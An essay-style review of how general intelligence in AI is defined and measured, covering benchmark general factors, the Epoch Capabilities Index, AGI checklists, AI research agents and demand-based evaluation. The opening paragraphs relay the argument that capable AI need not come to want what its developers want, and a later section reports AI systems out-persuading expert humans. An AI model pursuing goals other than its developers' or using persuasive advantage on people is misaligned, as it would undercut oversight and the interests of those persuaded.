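Forecasts are all checked against the same reality, so two minds that start with the same information should tend to agree more as they get better at prediction. But minds that get better at steering toward outcomes need not converge on the same goals. Generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem permits any consistent set of preferences, however strange. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training an AI to be more capable will make its predictions more accurate, but won't automatically make it want what its developers want.

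Mathematical results give some support to the contrast between prediction and action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when an ideal predictor forecasts a sequence that a program can generate, changing the predictor's reference machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. No such guarantee exists for AIXI, because an agent learns only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor learns the right answer whatever it guessed. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that starts out almost certain that breaking a particular routine will permanently end its reward. As long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, this agent never breaks it and so never discovers its mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making agents explore more can ease the problem, though exploring can be dangerous.

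This example also shows a limit to the argument that good predictors converge. Two agents with the same goal but different starting beliefs could follow different routines forever. Each would learn to predict the results of its own routine but remain wrong about the alternatives. Agents with different goals will also tend to see different parts of the world. So agents should converge on questions where they have similar evidence, but perhaps not on others.

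An objective score for each forecast also does not give an objective ranking of forecasters. If one forecaster is better at weather and another at elections, someone still has to decide how much each subject counts, as with the maze and the negotiation.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that prediction and steering are hard to separate in real systems. To predict how a material behaves, a scientist may have to plan an experiment, build the equipment and change her plan when something breaks. An AI that is very good at prediction may therefore need to be good at steering too.

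### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both. LeCun said on a podcast that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which humans play terribly compared with computers because we can't search through enough moves.

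Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He also found it amazing that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess.

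LeCun's chess example shows that humans perform poorly at one task, but they may still be able to learn a very wide range of tasks. Hassabis's definition, however, is too easy to satisfy, because even a cheap laptop can run any program given enough time and memory. People seem more general than a laptop with nothing installed on it because they can learn so much in one lifetime, and a definition that allows unlimited time can't account for this.

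### Adaptability instead of generality

LeCun and three colleagues developed his position a couple of months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing general with universal intelligence, because they think humans have neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, they say, people with finite memory and time can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. But this is equally true of every physical system, so we can't use it to judge which systems are more general than others.

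Goldfeder and colleagues propose that researchers aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead. A system with this property could learn to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. The measure is how fast the system learns new tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues say this is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling it general and to using humans as the benchmark.

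They mainly argue that specialists outperform generalists. If a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing, so they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, which can be useful even if no agent gets the top score. Their scale also gives environments unequal weights. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten environments have 99.9% of the total weight.

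The energy argument also assumes that tasks compete. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but can hurt when they don't. They expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to be worse at the protein task than a specialist, unless it contains specialised parts. This seems plausible, but a system with many specialised parts could still be general, in that it could do or learn many things.

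Speed of learning is easier to measure than performance on every task, but it raises some of the same problems. One system might learn faster than another because it already knows more or has faster chips. If one system can learn five trades in a day each and another fifty in a week each, we can't tell from speed alone which is more adaptable. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks, but leave others to define which ones are useful.

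### Average performance, with nothing behind it

A more modest approach is to give up on intelligence and measure how well a system does on average. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model M as

E(M) = Σ Q(t) × f(M, t), summed over all tasks t

where f(M, t) is how well the model does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the probability that the task comes up.

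This is nearly the same formula as Legg and Hutter's, with Q in place of the weights based on program length, so it is just as sensitive to the choice of weights. If we rescale the weights in the maze example to add up to 1, A's generality is 0.60 and B's is 0.47 under the first set, while A's is 0.30 and B's is 0.64 under the second. The advantage is that Q can describe the work somebody wants done, so a hospital and a law firm might rank two models differently and both could be right.

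Dhar and colleagues argue that nobody needs to assume that a hidden quantity called intelligence underlies the scores. They imagine an engineer who tries to build a robot for handball, badminton and polo by giving it "athletic intelligence", which they represent as a list of numbers that determines its performance in every sport. They say no finite list could work, because the sports have incompatible requirements. But a list of three numbers, one per sport, would satisfy their definition. The interesting question is whether far fewer numbers than tasks would be enough.

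They also admit that an average isn't enough, since one model might fail only at easy tasks and another only at hard ones, so they add a second measure, which is higher when a model's successes are concentrated in a narrow range of difficulty. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 3.5, while one that does the same up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11. This would be a strange measure of generality on its own, though it may describe how predictable a model's failures are.

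### What each definition keeps apart

The definitions distinguish different things, so two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about how intelligent it is.

| Definition | Keeps apart | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Luck in one environment and success across many | Ability, rationality, skill and wanting the reward |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning and existing skill | The various abilities that make learning efficient |
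| Learning across many domains | Range and level of performance | One shared ability and several |
| Prediction and steering | Accurate beliefs and choice of goals | Instrumental rationality and skill, in narrow or broad domains |
| Hassabis's general intelligence | What a system could learn in theory and what it can do now | Fast and slow learners |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Speed of learning and current performance | Better learning methods, more knowledge and faster hardware |
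| Average performance over tasks | Performance and whatever causes it | One broad ability and a collection of separate skills |

A system could consist of a hundred separate programs, each an expert at one trade and unable to learn anything new. If those trades make up all the work somebody needs, the system has almost perfect generality according to Dhar and colleagues, but Chollet would say it has no intelligence at all. Its average score would summarize its abilities well, but improving one program wouldn't improve the others, and the score wouldn't help predict how well the system would do at a new trade.

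## Do AI systems have a general factor of their own?

Researchers can use the method Spearman used on schoolboys to check whether AI systems that do well at one skill tend to do well at others. They treat each AI model as a person and each benchmark as a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 1,319 school maths problems scored by the percentage a model gets right. Nearly all of this research is about large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and use in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

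AI models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's do, and one general factor usually accounts for at least two-thirds of the variance. But AI models differ in ways that people don't. One may be a thousand times larger than another, or several years newer, and its developers may have trained it for the benchmarks used in the study. Researchers disagree about how much of the general factor remains after accounting for these differences.

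### From 29 models to 156

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that their statistical model fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with a sample this small.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. They compared these on 12 tests of reasoning, maths, reading and specialised knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The researchers had expected four broad abilities beneath it, as in people,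 but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

Part of the difference from humans comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions, and the typical reliability was 0.97. The subtests of a standard human IQ battery average 0.88. Correcting for this lower reliability would raise the human correlation from about 0.475 to 0.475 / 0.88 = 0.54, still well below the models' 0.73. The models' tests were also rather alike, since nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a single collection of exam-style questions, and none involved spatial ability.

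Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence". Gignac and Szodorai had argued earlier that language models may show only achievement, as a law graduate does by passing the bar exam. The new results didn't settle this, because a model could do well on many tests either by solving new problems or by having been trained on a lot of text.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 newer models on a more varied set of ten benchmarks, covering science, programming, competition maths, long documents, following instructions, and operating a computer through typed commands. One factor was enough, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Its correlations with the benchmarks ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond,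 a set of graduate-level science questions. If the factor is all that these two benchmarks have in common, they should correlate at 0.77 × 0.94, or about 0.72.

So the general factor isn't limited to exam questions or to models from 2024. But Haznitrama and colleagues don't report correcting for the models' size or release date.

### Did the general factor peak in 2024?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how the factor changed over time, using scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on newer ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of Krakauer's core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level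 science (GPQA Diamond). Among those 19, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

Krakauer then dropped the science benchmark, which left 22 models with complete scores, and split them into four periods.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
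| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies first took the same approach, building ever larger models, which improved all their abilities together, and then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer. He thinks a second dimension may have appeared at that point, separating models good at searching for a solution from those good at recalling facts.

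The evidence for this is thin, mainly because the last period contains only four models. With so few models, the first component of even four unrelated benchmarks would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, because a few random scores easily correlate by chance. A figure of 64% is therefore compatible with anything from no general factor to a fairly strong one. Krakauer says he can't test the two-factor structure in this period, and he found only one significant component in every sample large enough to test.

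The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is also uncertain. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 across eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.98. For a correlation of 0.73 across seven models, it runs from just below zero to 0.96.

Even a real fall wouldn't necessarily mean that models are specialising. Krakauer notes that the leading models pass 90% on one benchmark after another, and then their scores barely differ. Correlations shrink when scores bunch together, as they do among chess players of similar strength. When he pooled the models and added them one at a time in order of release, the first component always explained more than 90% of the variance across the four benchmarks.

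He also removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the method itself produces negative correlations. Removing the first component here is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score, so a model that is above its average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, the remaining correlations will average about −1/4 even without such a tradeoff.

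The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition maths and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school maths and programming at 0.53. These correlations could reflect a weak version of the broad abilities in the human hierarchy.

Krakauer emphasizes a "great rotation", in which the general factor changed direction when a Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, was added to the sample. The change was only 6.4 degrees, which means the two directions have a similarity of 0.994, where 1 is identical. He suggests that models now leave routine work to tools such as code interpreters. That may be true, but his benchmarks tested models working without tools, so the scores are poor evidence for it.

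The paper also miscounts its correlations in places. A set of k benchmarks has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so six benchmarks have 15 pairs, not the 28 given in the text, and five have 10, not 15. The abstract correctly gives 28 pairs for eight benchmarks. These errors don't affect the result, since Krakauer reports that the correlations were positive in all three sets.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different approach and assumes a single dimension from the start. Its Epoch Capabilities Index is a general capability score, meaning one number for an AI system, computed from its results on many benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch AI chooses these numbers so that the following formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

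expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is essentially the Elo formula with a benchmark as the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model four units above it should score 98%.

This method doesn't require all the models to have been tested on the same benchmarks. An old model and a new one may have no benchmarks in common, but models from the years between can link them, much as shared opponents link two chess players who have never played each other. Krakauer had to leave out half his models because of missing scores, a problem this method avoids.

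However, an index with one number per model can't show that a model is unusually good at maths for its overall level. In late 2025, Epoch AI examined the differences between models that remained after accounting for the main dimension. The next most important pattern mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others. Claude models were relatively good at tasks that require many actions in a row, and relatively weak at maths and interpreting images. So even if a single number summarises most of the differences between models, it may leave out some that matter to a person choosing between them.

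### Bigger and newer models do better at everything

A strong general factor can appear even among models whose abilities trade off perfectly. Suppose two small models and two large ones take two benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Small 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Large 1 | 80 | 90 |
| Large 2 | 90 | 80 |

The average score on each benchmark is 55. Across all four models, the correlation is 3,500 / 3,700, or about 0.95, and the first component accounts for 97% of the variance. But within each size, the correlation is −1, because the model that does better on A does worse on B. The general factor therefore wouldn't help someone choose between the two large models.

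The same thing would happen with people of different ages. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.45 among children of the same age. If we add older and younger children, so that differences in age double the variance of each test, the correlation rises to (0.45 + 1) / (1 + 1), or about 0.73, which is the average correlation Ilić and Gignac found for language models. Psychologists avoid this by comparing people with others of their own age, as Spearman did when he adjusted his exam rankings.

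Krakauer made a similar adjustment for release date. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and measured how far each model was above or below it. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores. Removing this trend reduced the first component's share of the variance on the five benchmarks from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between the benchmarks were still positive. The steady improvement of AI therefore makes the factor look stronger than it is, but doesn't fully explain it.

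His adjustment doesn't account for size, which varies a lot even among models released in the same month. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the values inside a model that training sets. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

### Separating size from capability

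Kearns tried to separate size from capability using 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard. He compared their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes parsing logical formulas, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size could predict.

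A simple formula shows what this implies. If size accounts for a share s of the variation in each of two tasks, and the tasks correlate at r, then after removing size they should correlate at

(r − s) / (1 − s)

A share of 0.31 gives (0.64 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or 0.48. That share fits Kearns's results for the individual puzzles, where size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation. So size explains a good part of the positive manifold, but the remaining correlations are as strong as those between people's test scores.

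Some of what remains may still be due to scale. Models also improve when developers train them on more text or with more computing power, and the number of parameters doesn't capture this. Two models with 7 billion parameters can differ greatly in how much training they received.

Kearns also built what he calls a structured capabilities model. An ordinary factor analysis assumes only that hidden capabilities produce the scores, with some error. In his version, size influences the capabilities, and the capabilities then influence the scores:

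adjusted scores = loadings × (weights × log of size) + error

The loadings represent how much each puzzle depends on each capability, and the weights represent how much each capability grows with size. Kearns also adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and for their usual S-shaped rise, as in Epoch AI's formula. With this adjustment, on a task where guessing doesn't help, going from 90% to 95% counts nearly twice as much as going from 50% to 60%.

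In the ordinary analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the puzzles shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was "illusory" and only a proxy for size.

His own comparisons don't support this. When he adjusted the scores but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the change of scale. His method also allows factors to correlate, and the three largest probably do, since they all increase with size. A general factor could then explain those correlations, as g does for Thurstone's abilities.

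The evidence for the structured model as a whole is mixed. It fits better than the version without size on measures that penalise complexity, but worse on the others. Its predictions for puzzles Kearns held back were more accurate on average than an existing method's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Related models and practice for the test

Many language models are closely related, unlike most people who take an IQ test. Developers often train an existing model a little further, so hundreds of entries on a leaderboard may descend from a few originals. Ilić and Gignac removed models of the same size with similar names, but two descendants of one model can have quite different names. Their 591 models therefore provide less evidence than 591 independent ones would.

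Krakauer adds that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their scores may correlate even if the models share no method of reasoning. Text common to all the models can't explain why some do better than others. But if one developer uses more or better text on all subjects, its model could score higher in history, law and chemistry simply by learning more facts about each.

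Developers also train their models towards well-known benchmarks, which can create a general factor even when scores would otherwise be unrelated. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100). Half of the developers, chosen at random, then train their models for both benchmarks and gain 20 points on each. This adds 100 to the variance of each benchmark, all of it shared, so the correlation rises from 0 to 100 / 200, or 0.5. The resulting factor measures which developers trained for the benchmarks. If each developer trained for only one benchmark, the correlation would fall.

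None of these studies measured how much models were trained for particular tests, so the effect of such training on the observed correlations is unknown. Researchers could compare scores on published benchmarks with scores on new questions that developers have never seen. If training for particular tests explains the general factor, the factor should be much weaker on the new questions.

### Do the benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

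A benchmark has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. A model might score well on maths problems because it is good at maths, but it might also have seen the answers during training. Kearns cites several other problems, including wrong answer keys and studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted the scores a lot, though it wouldn't stop a person who could do the arithmetic.

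Kearns argues that using many benchmarks helps because the flaws of each should average out. This works for flaws specific to one benchmark, such as a badly worded instruction, but not for flaws the benchmarks share. All 19 of his puzzles are multiple-choice, so if some models handle that format better than others, the format will make the scores correlate.

The general factor also depends on which benchmarks researchers include. When Krakauer added a sixth, a harder version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro, only nine models had scores on all six. Programming and MMLU-Pro scores correlated at just 0.04, and his figures imply that the first component accounted for 62% of the variance instead of 90%. The smaller number of models may explain some of the drop, but adding one benchmark shouldn't lower the share this much if the factor is as dominant as the 90% figure suggests.

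Most benchmarks also consist of tasks that researchers can write down and score automatically. A general factor in those scores may not extend to work such as comforting a patient or running a shop.

### What the factor can mean beside human g

The link with size, which Kearns treats as a reason to doubt the general factor, could equally be a reason to take it seriously. Developers can build versions of a model in different sizes and compare their scores, whereas psychologists can't enlarge a person's brain and test her again. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment in which researchers built versions of Google's PaLM 2 with between 3.9 and 16.1 billion parameters and ran them on 27 benchmarks. The larger versions did better, though not equally on every test. Size therefore comes closer to being a common cause of AI test scores than anything researchers have found for human scores.

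Schooling can raise all of a child's marks by teaching her many separate things. A larger model may improve in the same way, by having room for more separate skills, as in Thomson's theory, or it may have a better general method of solving problems. The correlations between benchmarks could be the same in both cases. To tell which is true, researchers would have to study individual models, as with animals, for example by disabling the parts that a model uses for one kind of task and testing it on the others.

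A strong general factor also doesn't mean that the models are good at anything. The typical model in Ilić and Gignac's sample solved fewer than 9% of the school maths problems. Gignac and Szodorai have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for the positive manifold among AI systems, by analogy with human g. A group of models that do badly on every test could have general intelligence in that sense, but most people use the phrase to mean a machine that can do roughly what humans can.

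The machine factor may also consist of different abilities from the human one. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models versions of three psychological tests used on people, including Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid reasoning. The models' scores on the picture version of Raven's correlated at only 0.09 with their average performance on ordinary benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, but even 0.68 would be low for a test of an ability so close to human g.

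The tasks that were hard for the models also differed from those that were hard for people. People did much better on Raven's problems with pictures than on a version made of letters and symbols, while the models did better with text. In a task about finding tokens hidden in boxes, people mainly struggled to remember where they had looked. The models had a full record of their moves, but some failed to use it. The versions of these tests that are hard for one person are usually hard for another, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely, but for the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative, so the tasks that people find easy were a poor guide to what those models could do.

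## Can a general score predict what an AI system will be good at?

Someone choosing an AI system for a job usually has benchmark scores but no results for the job itself. An overall score should help, because scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. At the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found, 0.73, a model that is above average on one test has about a 76% chance of being above average on another. But this only predicts how the model will rank among other models, and even the best of them may be unable to do the job.

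### What makes up a score of 57%

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from psychologists' hierarchy of human mental abilities and make each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
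| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Researchers call such a profile "jagged". A person who got full marks in mathematics but couldn't remember anything new from one day to the next would probably have a neurological disorder. The total also doesn't show which abilities improved. It rose by 30 points between the two models, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve at all.

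A system with 5.7 points for every ability would have the same total as GPT-5, 57. It would be worse than GPT-5 at mathematics homework, but probably better at looking after the same customers for months. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights for a similar reason. A system could earn 9 points for speed and zero for storing memories, and he doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent.

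*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root is also defensible and would penalise weaknesses more, but it would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 0%.

Models released since GPT-5 may have closed some of these gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the ten-ability definition excludes autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. So even a system that scored 100% might be unable to run a long project by itself.

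### Good engineers, poor researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents projects of this kind. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

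The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing directory and fixed it. The researchers only patched a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

The papers were still bad. One scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it tried a few possible warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

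Even people who work on AI didn't foresee this combination. Twelve of the study's coauthors made predictions before the experiments. Nine of the eleven who answered one of the questions expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. They were more realistic about the papers, with a median estimate of 30% for a weak accept or better.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias seems unlikely to explain the rejections, since the agents' own reviewing tool never accepted the drafts either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, and nearly all the same failings appeared.

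### Better than champion debaters, at full speed

AI systems did much better at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), with 18,978 conversations in all. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters, and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were more persuasive even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, and win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems kept their advantage even after the experts had practised against the AI that beat them and studied what it would have said.

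The coached experts matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human response speed and message length. So its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. It may be no better than a canvasser at judging what will persuade a particular listener, and its advantage might shrink in a spoken conversation, which limits how fast anyone can deliver information.

### One model, two scores

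The software around a model can also change how well it performs. For example, a model might get 60% on a benchmark with the testers' standard software, but 90% with software its developer built to manage the text the model works from.

Both scores depend on the software as well as the model. The lower score is fairer for comparing the model with others that ran on the standard software, but a customer who will use the developer's software may care more about the higher one.

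GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories has the same problem. Reynolds says many current models compensate by using very long inputs or looking things up in an outside store. The system has a kind of memory only if the testers count these aids as part of it. But better software may not fix every weakness, and the paper in the research study still fell short after the model and software were changed.

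### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should expect uneven abilities from AI systems. They call intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it works like ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't, so an octopus is stranger than a dog, and an AI system is stranger than either. A strange intelligence can be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, even within one subject.

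Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this to criticise a common argument against AI. Researchers can make a program misidentify what is in an image by changing it in ways no person would notice, and critics conclude that the program never understood what it was looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a single gross error would prove this only if all abilities lay on one scale, so that anything that fails an easy test must also fail the harder ones. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which such programs responded consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions, and their mistakes might look just as foolish to a creature that doesn't make them.

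A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the same blunder can be strong evidence about a person and weak evidence about a machine. Suppose you think someone is equally likely to be broadly capable or not, and that 1% of capable people would make a certain blunder, compared with 50% of the rest. Once she makes it, the chance that she is capable falls to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50) ≈ 2%

Suppose that 40% of broadly capable machines would make the blunder, as would 50% of the rest. If a machine was equally likely to be capable or not, seeing it make the blunder lowers the chance that it is capable from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50), or about 44%. The change is small because capable machines blunder nearly as often as the others.

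Some language models score higher on IQ tests than the average person, which raises the same difficulty. People who do well on these tests tend to have many other abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is a fact about one species and may not hold for a system that works differently and learned from different material. Models' scores on Raven's matrices and on ordinary benchmarks had a correlation of just 0.09, which fits their argument, though the figure came from only ten models.

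Their argument is weaker against a score that combines many tests. They say that reducing intelligence to one number loses a lot of information if different abilities correlate weakly, and they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that human skills do. But a century of research on the positive manifold has found that human test scores correlate, and AI benchmark scores correlate even more strongly. Their argument is stronger for tasks that don't resemble any benchmark.

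A mistake can also matter a lot even if it reveals little about general ability. A program that keeps mistaking strawberries for toy poodles is useless for sorting fruit, even if it is very capable at other tasks.

### Rating what a task demands

If one number isn't enough, testers could rate each system on several abilities and each task on how much of each ability it needs. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a version of which *Nature* published in 2026.

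They rate every question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. They also record how likely a guess is to be wrong.

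GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, following a written guide with examples for each level. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 questions, and the ratings they agreed on matched GPT-4o's well.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models. To measure Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only the 3,785 questions whose demand for that knowledge was at least as high as their demand on any other scale. They calculated how often the model was right at each level of demand and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, so the model's ability on that scale is 4.3. Repeating this for the other scales gives an ability profile of 18 numbers.

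Unlike a percentage, these numbers don't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the science questions correctly. If the testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its percentage would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The numbers also stay the same when someone adds other models to the study, whereas a general factor can change.

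Level 4 on one scale may be much easier than level 4 on another, which makes it risky to say that a model is better at, for example, understanding people than at chemistry. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 should be able to answer a level 4 question. But in one of the guide's level 4 examples for understanding other minds, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question is where Sally will look for it, and most five-year-olds know that she will look in the basket.

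### A polygon with 2,019 corners

Another example in the guide shows how the ratings work. A convex polygon with 2,019 corners is cut along the 2,019 diagonals that join each corner to the third one along. The problem is to find the smallest possible number of pieces.

The guide puts this problem at level 1 for spatial reasoning and at 5 or more for logical reasoning, although it sounds like a test of spatial imagination. You can solve it by counting. Each diagonal crosses four others, so there are 2,019 × 4 / 2 = 4,038 crossings. The uncut polygon is one piece, and each diagonal and each crossing adds one more, which makes 6,058. Whenever three diagonals meet at one point, there is one fewer piece. A further argument shows that this can happen at 1,009 points at most, so the answer is 5,049.

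Imagine two models that know enough mathematics to attempt the puzzle. Model A has an ability of 5.5 in logical reasoning and 3 in spatial reasoning, and model B has the reverse. Their averages are identical, so an average would predict that they do equally well. If the puzzle's logical demand is exactly 5, the profiles predict that A has a better than even chance of solving it and that B will probably fail because its logical reasoning is too weak. Improving B's spatial reasoning further wouldn't help. B would be the better choice for working out how to fit furniture into a van.

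The puzzle has been published, however, so a model might answer correctly because it has seen the puzzle before. Zhou and colleagues include atypicality to avoid mistaking memory for an ability to reason.

### How well do the ratings predict?

For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program for each model instead of comparing abilities with demands directly. They train it on the ratings of each question and whether the model answered correctly. The program is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees to estimate the model's chance of answering a new question correctly.

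The researchers tested the forecasts on pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The score is the share of pairs in which the program gave the first question a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect forecaster would score 1. The researchers compared their method with a small language model that they trained to forecast success from the text of the questions, and with a random forest that used only standard numerical codes for the words. The scores are averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

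| What the program has to forecast | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word codes | The model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The demand ratings do best on unfamiliar material. Their lead over the trained language model on new tasks is small, as one of the paper's co-authors admits in *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their advantage is clearer in estimating the chance of success. On new tasks, their estimates differed from the actual success rate by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the language model.

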